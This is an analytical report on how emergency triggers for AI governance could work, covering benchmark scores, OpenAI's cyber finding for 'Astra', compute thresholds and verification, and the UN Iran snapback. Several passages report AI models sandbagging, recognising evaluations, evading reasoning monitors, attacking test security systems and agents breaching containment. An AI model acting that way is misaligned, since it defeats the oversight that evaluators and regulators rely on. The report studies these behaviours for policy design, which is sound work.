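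ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares developers' models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The adapter score is the better guide for a clause about danger, since a capable attacker would use the best tools available. A clause about who is ahead has to compare both sides on the same harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like gain was about 55 points, not 92. That is still enormous, but the difference could easily decide whether a trigger defined as a sudden jump between models is met.

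A high score may also overstate what a model can do outside the test. ARC Prize cautions that its puzzles have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published it. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A project that accelerated because a rival topped such an index could be responding to a false alarm.

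### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

A developer has already applied a capability trigger for hacking to Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

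Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgment, and OpenAI's procedure relies on that judgment. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject the group's advice on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. The procedure is a hybrid trigger, but its certifiers work for the company that wants to sell the model.

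On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The company tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

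The firm finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws. That test therefore cannot distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. Astra might also have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. The expert tests are the strongest evidence because they come closest to the wording of the threshold.

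In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. By the time it called Astra Critical, OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release and had already restarted the large training run for future versions that it had held back, so the formal finding stopped very little. OpenAI had shown most of its restraint in the 25 days before the finding, when it acted on a suspicion even though its framework did not require it to treat that suspicion as a finding. That was responsible, but it also shows that a developer can choose when to certify that a model has reached a threshold, and can wait until doing so would restrict little of its work.

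"Cannot rule out" is a precautionary default, a rule that treats the condition as met until the evidence shows otherwise. Like a lower threshold, it reduces misses and increases false alarms. In an invented example, testers examine 100 models near the threshold, of which 20 are dangerous. If they act only on proof, they might stop 12 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. If they act unless they can rule the danger out, they might stop 19 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. The precautionary rule prevents 7 misses but adds 38 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easily met when a miss could allow a severe cyberattack and a false alarm means a pause of a few weeks.

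A precautionary default also gives developers more reason to test. A developer that runs few tests will rarely trigger a clause that requires proof of danger, but it has to test to get out of a clause that applies until somebody rules the danger out. Users bear some of the burden of this default. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

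The same default would be dangerous in a fast-track clause. The partners can almost never rule out that a secretive rival is close to a breakthrough, so a clause that suspended vetoes whenever they couldn't rule it out could be invoked nearly all the time.

### Testing a rival's model

A joint project can make its members hand over their models, but rivals have no such duty. Testers can still examine some rival models because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced some of Z.ai's published results.

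AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI used short tasks and a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI (2026) had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. The table shows how many months earlier a comparable American model had come out.

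| Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Nearly 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | About 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | Over 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | About 2 |

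The entry of over seven months is an inference from the simulated attack, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. AISI's summary of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

If a fast-track clause took effect when a rival came within six months, GLM-5.2 would trigger it on short hacking tasks but not on the simulated attack, and would be borderline across all fields. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the outcome would depend on whether the partners believed the developer. A rival has a commercial incentive to choose tests that flatter its model, and a partner that wants to remove the vetoes has an incentive to cite those tests. CAISI limited this kind of gaming by choosing its tests before it saw the results and by including some non-public ones.

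To combine different tests, CAISI uses a method from the scoring of school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the models' successes and failures. The odds that a model solves a task depend only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but a rival model could be far behind overall and close behind at hacking, as GLM-5.2 was.

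AISI attached several caveats to its estimate. It did not tune its set-up for the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because the networks had no defenders and there were fewer of them than short tasks. The estimate covers only hacking, and it does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April.

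### Models that nobody outside can test

Even a short delay in publishing the weights limits what testers can do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave joint results from British and American testers on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate had a wider uncertainty interval than those for other models. They still found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

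Testers cannot measure a model that a rival keeps entirely in-house. Fortune (2026) reports that even OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week after it happened. Outsiders heard about the unreleased model involved because OpenAI chose to disclose the incident, and a hostile state might not make that choice.

This also distorts any lag that testers calculate from release dates. Suppose American developers release a model one month after finishing it, a rival waits four months, and the rival's public models trail by six months. Three of those months come from the rival's longer delay, so the real gap is three months. A rival could make itself look further behind by holding models back, or closer by rushing a release. Tests of a rival's public models would therefore not settle the alarmed partner's claim in the joint-project scenario.

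### Models that recognise a test

A test can also miss a danger because the model performs worse on it than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Weak elicitation by the developer has the same effect, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot easily tell the two apart. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned to handle sandbagging by finding ways to elicit the model's full ability or, failing that, by using a conservative upper bound on it. A trigger could include the same precautionary default for cases where sandbagging is suspected.

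Sandbagging is more worrying if a model can tell when it is being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of testing in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

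A test of Astra soon produced a result that is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning more inclined to stay within the limits people set. That may well be true, but a model that recognised it was being tested would have produced the same result.

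Later models have made this explanation harder to dismiss. In November, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so. He also worries that sandbagging might affect the biological tests. GPT-6.2's scores on one set of these fell slightly, which could equally be noise.

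A high score without cheating shows that a model has the ability, while a low score may show only that the testers failed to find it. One high score can therefore reasonably trigger a power to stop the model, but a low score on the same test should not be enough to end that power. Before lifting a restriction, a certifier would also want evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use and what incidents its developer has seen.

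METR says that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. If a rival published its model's weights, a certifier would have only part of that access. The certifier could examine how the model works inside, but not how the rival trained it or what the rival's staff had seen it do.

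## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is an attractive objective trigger because outsiders may be able to see some of a rival's chip purchases and power use, even when testers cannot examine the model it keeps in-house. The European Union already uses training compute to decide which AI models carry extra legal duties, but it relies on developers to report the figure. A state racing for a breakthrough would have no reason to report its compute, so a treaty or joint project would need another way to find out how much it used.

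### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision.

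*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the duties that the EU AI Act places on companies whose models pass 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. They must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties are continuous, so passing the threshold does not start an emergency. Article 93 is closer to an emergency power, because it lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

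The company that offers the model, called the provider, counts the training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the early start on the grounds that training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing power in advance. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips can pass 10^25 in under four days, so if the two weeks ran only from that point, the Commission might first hear of a month-long run when it was half finished.

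A provider can seek an exception by giving "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category. Training compute therefore determines which providers must make this case, and the Commission decides it by judging the model's capabilities.

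This is a precautionary default, like OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August, except that a regulator weighs the evidence, rather than the company that wants to sell the model. The provider would still run most of the tests the regulator relied on.

### Models below the threshold

A compute threshold alone would miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, therefore argue that training compute should set a model's minimum classification but not cap it. The AI Act takes this approach by letting the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. The Commission lists capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among its criteria.

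A designation is a discretionary declaration, but it is more constrained than Lutnick's letter about Fable 5. The criteria are public, and a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. However, a designation has no expiry date, and a company that the Commission wrongly designated would have the extra duties for at least six months unless a court intervened.

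The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. In June 2026, it appointed 60 independent experts to the panel. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three from any country, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. It also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 experts, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

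This arrangement separates the people who raise an alarm from the officials who act on it. The experts gain no power from an alert, and the Commission cannot claim their formal support without persuading 31 of them. Thirty-one people with other jobs may not reach agreement within a day, but the panel can adopt more specific procedures, so it could arrange a quick vote for urgent cases. An alert only permits the Commission to investigate, and a Commission that did not want a dispute could leave it unanswered.

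### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers, which gives some protection against false reports of compute.

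By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. These covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but no qualified alert, and the Commission does not appear to have announced one, or designated a model below the threshold, by then. So far the panel has had influence by advising on an investigation, which needed no majority vote.

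The investigation has raised doubts about whether the Act covers unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The more capable of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to it. This weakens the main advantage of a compute trigger, which is that it can warn regulators before a model is finished. Their powers may not begin until the developer offers the model to customers, and might never cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

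### What a cluster of chips can do

A joint project would want to apply a compute threshold to a rival that files no reports. Suppose its members learn that the rival has a cluster of 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. Assuming the cluster achieves 35% of its maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, it performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days and 10^27 in about 330 days.

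The same assumptions give the time this cluster would need to reach other thresholds and the number of chips needed to reach each one in a year.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban under the same treaty | 8 hours | 90 |
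| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 3.3 days | 900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | FRONTIER Act | 33 days | 9,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | A possible future threshold | 330 days | 91,000 |

The cluster could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in the three months that the alarmed partner gave its allies. That is consistent with the partner's claim, but equally consistent with an ordinary commercial service. The calculation doesn't show whether the rival is using the cluster to train one large model, run hundreds of small experiments or answer questions from millions of chatbot users.

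The estimate also depends on the assumed efficiency. At 20% of the maximum, the three-month total would be 1.6 × 10^26, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^26. Whether the rival had crossed a clause's threshold of 2 × 10^26 would therefore depend on its actual efficiency, which only the rival knows.

Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by measuring capacity itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies that rent out computing power to report clusters of chips linked by fast connections and capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the example has exactly that capacity. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still considers it proof that governments can administer such reporting, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat.

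Computing capacity is a sensible trigger for a duty to report or admit inspectors, but it would be a poor one for suspending vetoes, because a rival that built one large data centre would meet the condition permanently, whatever it did there.

### Checking a rival's compute

Ansari grades 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to being usable. The table combines some of those grades with other evidence an outsider might collect.

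| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The developer's own count for each run | Whether the count is right, or whether a run is missing | In use in the EU |
| Chip sales | Roughly how many chips a country has bought | Smuggled or rented chips, and what buyers do with them | Export controls exist, but they do not track chips after sale |
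| Cloud companies' records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Work on a rival's own machines | Usable now |
| Power use and satellite images | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how big it is | Whether it is training AI | Usable now for rough estimates |
| On-site inspection | The chips, logs and wiring at a declared site | Undeclared sites | No international system for AI |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip performs | Work on older chips that have no meter | Years of development needed |

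#### Reports, sales and rentals

Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States established an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. Chip sales offer a partial check, because a company can only train a model on chips it has access to. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the controls alone do not show whether a buyer in a third country has passed the chips on. They also do not stop a company from renting equivalent chips abroad or combining a larger number of slower ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry and checks on where chips are after sale. Such a registry would first have to find the chips already sold, and an uncooperative state would have a strong reason to hide them.

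Cloud companies already record chip use for billing. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if only 20 of a cloud company's 1,000 large jobs were AI training, software that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would find 19 of the 20 and also flag 49 of the other 980, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be genuine. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works against a customer who disguises a training run as something else.

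#### Power and satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. At that power, a 33-day training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 110 gigawatt-hours. Satellite photographs can show the buildings and their cooling equipment, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

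Neither method shows what computation is running, because climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. A certifier relying on power monitoring could not say how likely a false alarm was, which is a serious problem if the finding would suspend other governments' rights.

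#### Inspectors and metered chips

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and compare the operators' logs with electricity meter readings. They could tell training from other work much more easily than someone relying on satellite images, but the rival has to declare the site and let them in. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with undeclared sites and refused access, but no international body has a similar right to inspect AI data centres. Inspection is therefore better suited to a treaty among states that have accepted limits than to a fast-track clause aimed at a state outside the project.

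A meter inside each chip could reduce the need for visits. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors and draws down an allowance of authorised computation, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in H100s, but Ansari considers these the easiest to defeat because they were designed to find faults, not resist tampering.

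Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. A government that ordered them today would wait between five and a half and eight years. By then, the few companies and countries that dominate advanced chip manufacturing may have lost that position, and a rival might make its own chips without meters.

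For devices that states must trust, Ansari recommends aiming for tamper-evidence, meaning that interference leaves traces, rather than trying to keep every government out. A treaty could then make a broken seal the trigger, so nobody would have to prove what the chips had computed. But seals also break by accident, so the treaty would need someone to hear the operator's explanation before members acted.

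### Staying under the threshold

A developer can keep its reported compute low, or keep others from adding it up, without giving up much capability. The simplest method is to split a run among several data centres. The AI Act requires the provider to count the cumulative total, so splitting the run does not change its legal position, but it does make the total harder for anyone else to see.

On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 79 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. If the warning came at half the threshold, a customer who divided the run equally among three companies would use about 26 million chip-hours at each, so none would issue a warning. The companies could catch this only by pooling customer records, possibly across several countries.

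Distillation is harder to regulate because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, giving it much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. The EU's guidelines partly address this by counting a smaller variant as general-purpose AI if the larger model it came from qualifies. That rule concerns the AI Act's basic duties and does not by itself put the smaller model in the systemic-risk category. When a company distils a rival's model, it does not perform the original training, so even a perfect count of its own operations would underestimate how close it is to the frontier.

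Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more compute after training. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when it reasoned for longer, with the same training compute. A developer that wanted to stay under a training-compute limit could train a somewhat smaller model and let it reason for longer. A trigger based on cluster size would partly catch this, because the extra reasoning also needs chips.

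### Why the number goes out of date

A fixed threshold would become outdated even if nobody tried to avoid it. Suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^26 next year and 1.1 × 10^26 the year after, so a clause that still named 10^27 would no longer cover it. The cluster of 100,000 chips would need 330 days to train it now, 110 days next year and 37 days the year after.

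Meanwhile, Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same capability would have to divide the threshold by three every year, while one who wants to cover only the leading models would have to multiply it by four. If they started with the same threshold, theirs would differ by a factor of 144 after two years.

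The AI Act leaves room both to cover a fixed level of capability and to single out the most advanced models. The passage explaining the threshold, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls for adjusting it to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which would usually mean lowering it to keep covering the same capability. But the Commission has also said it may update the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which would mean raising it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Developers whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 would benefit from that change, so the Commission should expect them to argue that the threshold was meant only for the most advanced models. Drafters of an emergency trigger should usually choose the fixed capability, because a model that could help with a devastating attack does not become safer when other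 models overtake it.

### Treaty limits and how to change them

Treaty proposals use compute as a limit rather than as a reason for closer supervision. The low limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leave a large safety margin but make verification much harder. About 90 H100-class chips could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in a year. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 130 kilowatts, which is less than the average power used to train BLOOM, a 2022 language model, and too little for a satellite to detect. A single chip could reach the monitoring level in 330 days. The treaty therefore has to track individual chips, which is why the draft puts so much emphasis on locating them.

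*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes enforcing a compute limit through the chips. Its "pause button" includes tamper-proof caps that stop a chip after a set number of operations, and licences that operators must renew to keep their chips running. In principle, nobody would have to declare a violation, because the excess run could not happen. But whoever controlled the caps and licences would hold a great deal of power. A government could, for example, withhold licences from a competitor and blame a technical fault.

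The paper considers other measures of a cluster's power, such as how quickly its chips reach their memory and exchange data. It concludes that these are useful for investigations but too complicated and variable to serve as the trigger. It recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to keep the compute limit current and that regulators have the power to revise it quickly. The panel would use broad capability tests to check whether new models achieve the same results with less compute. For example, if a new model matched last year's best 10^25 model using only 4 × 10^24, the panel could cut the limit by the same proportion. The paper also proposes a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

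The method can respond only to efficiency gains that the panel knows about. If a rival found a way to train with a tenth of the compute and kept it secret, it would still face a limit set for less efficient methods, so it would have a good reason not to publish. The safety margin protects against small secret gains, but probably not against a breakthrough.

Lawmakers disagree about who should be able to move a threshold. The EU lets the Commission do so without the full Parliament voting to approve it. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory government testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would need Congress's approval by joint resolution. That would stop an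 official from lowering the threshold to catch a particular company. However, if Congress took 18 months to approve a change and efficiency continued to triple every year, developers could by then match a 10^26 model with about a fifth of the compute. MIRI's treaty takes a middle position by letting its Director-General make thirty-day changes.

A treaty could instead include a formula that cut the limit by a fixed proportion each year unless members voted otherwise. Ansari notes that the AI Act has no such automatic adjustment. A formula would leave members little opportunity to time changes for political reasons, and a member that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the others rather than just block a revision. If efficiency gains slowed, the limit would become stricter than its drafters intended unless members agreed to relax it.

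## The return of UN sanctions on Iran by a single complaint

In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran on terms that put the burden on whoever wanted leniency, as a treaty limit that tightens automatically does. Any state in the nuclear deal could start a process to restore the sanctions by complaining, and no veto could stop it. Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025. Russia and China have since obstructed enforcement by other means, and the inspectors whose measurements supported the complaint can no longer see the uranium.

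### How the snapback works

Iran made the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015 with the European Union, Germany and the Council's five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a stock of at most 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. In return, the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure for restoring the sanctions is known as the snapback:

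1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, all six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.
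4. The complaining state can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The snapback keeps that rule, but the Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted instead of whether to impose them.

| | Ordinary vote to impose sanctions | Snapback vote to keep sanctions lifted |
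|---|---|---|
| One permanent member votes against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members vote in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

A permanent member that complains can therefore guarantee the sanctions' return by vetoing continued relief. Germany can also complain but has no veto, so it needs a permanent member to vote against relief or seven members to withhold their support.

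The negotiators designed the snapback to prevent a veto by a permanent member, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025). Under the ordinary rules, Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions after Iran broke its promises, so Western governments would have permanently given up their main leverage. Russia had some reason to accept the design because the deal had its own procedure for settling disputes, which Russia's ambassador welcomed as "reliable filters" when the Council voted. Iran warned that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honoring its commitments, which gave other participants a reason not to complain lightly.

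The deal sets numerical limits, but the trigger is a discretionary declaration. The resolution does not define "significant" or require the inspectors to confirm a breach, so the trigger depends on what the complaining state believes. In November 2019, Iran had 372 kilograms of enriched uranium, which was above the deal's limit, and in February 2020 it had 132.7 tonnes of heavy water against a limit of 130. A state that wanted to end the deal could have called either excess significant.

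Reversing the veto replaces one kind of error with another. Suppose each permanent member has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of the five will block a justified response under the ordinary rules, and the same chance that at least one will force an unjustified response under the snapback. Allies tend to agree, so real members' errors are not independent, but no voting rule can remove both risks.

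A joint AGI project could use a reversed veto to stop a dangerous model. One member's complaint would switch the model off immediately, since it could do harm during a 30-day wait, and it would stay off unless the members voted to restart it. The same rule would be dangerous in a fast-track clause, because a partner could claim that a rival was three months from a breakthrough, declare an emergency, and then veto any attempt to restore the other partners' vetoes.

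### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020, it asked the Council to extend restrictions on arms sales to Iran that were due to expire in October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Six days after the vote, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was breaking the deal. A snapback would have restored the arms restrictions without a majority, so the United States seems to have been trying to get what it had just failed to win in a vote.

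Craft (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, made the American legal case that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants" and that only a new resolution could change that list. She added that the Council could have limited the power to states "currently" in the deal but had not. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. Borrell (2020), the deal's coordinator, noted in *JCPOA* that the United States had ended its participation by presidential memorandum and had taken no part since. Britain, France and Germany called the American notification "incapable of having legal effect" in the FCDO's *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (2020).

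The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, said that he could take no further action without consensus. VOA reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote that there was "uncertainty" over whether the process had begun, and that he would not support the sanctions while that uncertainty lasted. The American notification therefore had almost no practical effect at the UN, which shows that a mechanism can be automatic on paper and still depend on officials accepting that somebody has started it.

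Craft's reading fit the wording better, but her opponents' fit the purpose better, since the power was part of a bargain that the United States had abandoned. A sentence saying what happens to the power when a participant leaves would have settled the question. The agreement for a joint AGI project would need the same sentence, because a partner that left would still know which complaint would do the most damage.

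### The European complaint in 2025

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) circulated the foreign ministers' evidence in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*. Most of it came from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran's stock of enriched uranium had reached 8,413 kilograms, including 409 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Iran had also restarted enrichment at its Fordow site and stopped the inspectors from monitoring the deal.

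Iran's stock was far over the limit whether the uranium or the whole gas is counted. The limit is 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors' figure of 8,413 kilograms appears to count only the uranium, which would make the stock 41 times the limit. If the figure counted the whole gas, the stock would be 28 times the limit.

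Iran, Russia and China instead disputed the E3's right to complain. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that the three had forfeited their status as participants through "flagrant violations", as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains. The E3 had kept some national sanctions and had not delivered the economic benefits that Iran expected after the United States left. Iran was using the E3's own argument from 2020, that a state could lose its status as a participant. But the United States had announced that it was leaving, while the E3 had stayed in the deal and kept attending its meetings. If an alleged breach were enough to disqualify a state, any accused government could block a complaint by accusing the complainant of a breach too.

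The objection about skipped steps was stronger. Under the deal, a complaint should first go to the participants' Joint Commission and its dispute mechanism, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. Russia argued that the E3 had never completed this process. The E3 replied that they had referred Iran's breaches to the mechanism in January 2020, that the participants had agreed to extend the timetable, and that years of talks had followed. But the E3 had also suspended the process.

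Resolution 2231 favours the E3 on this point, because it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures and does not require them to do so before complaining. But Russia had accepted the snapback partly because of those procedures, and a referral more than five years old was a weak substitute for a new one. The E3 could probably have avoided the argument by making a new referral in July.

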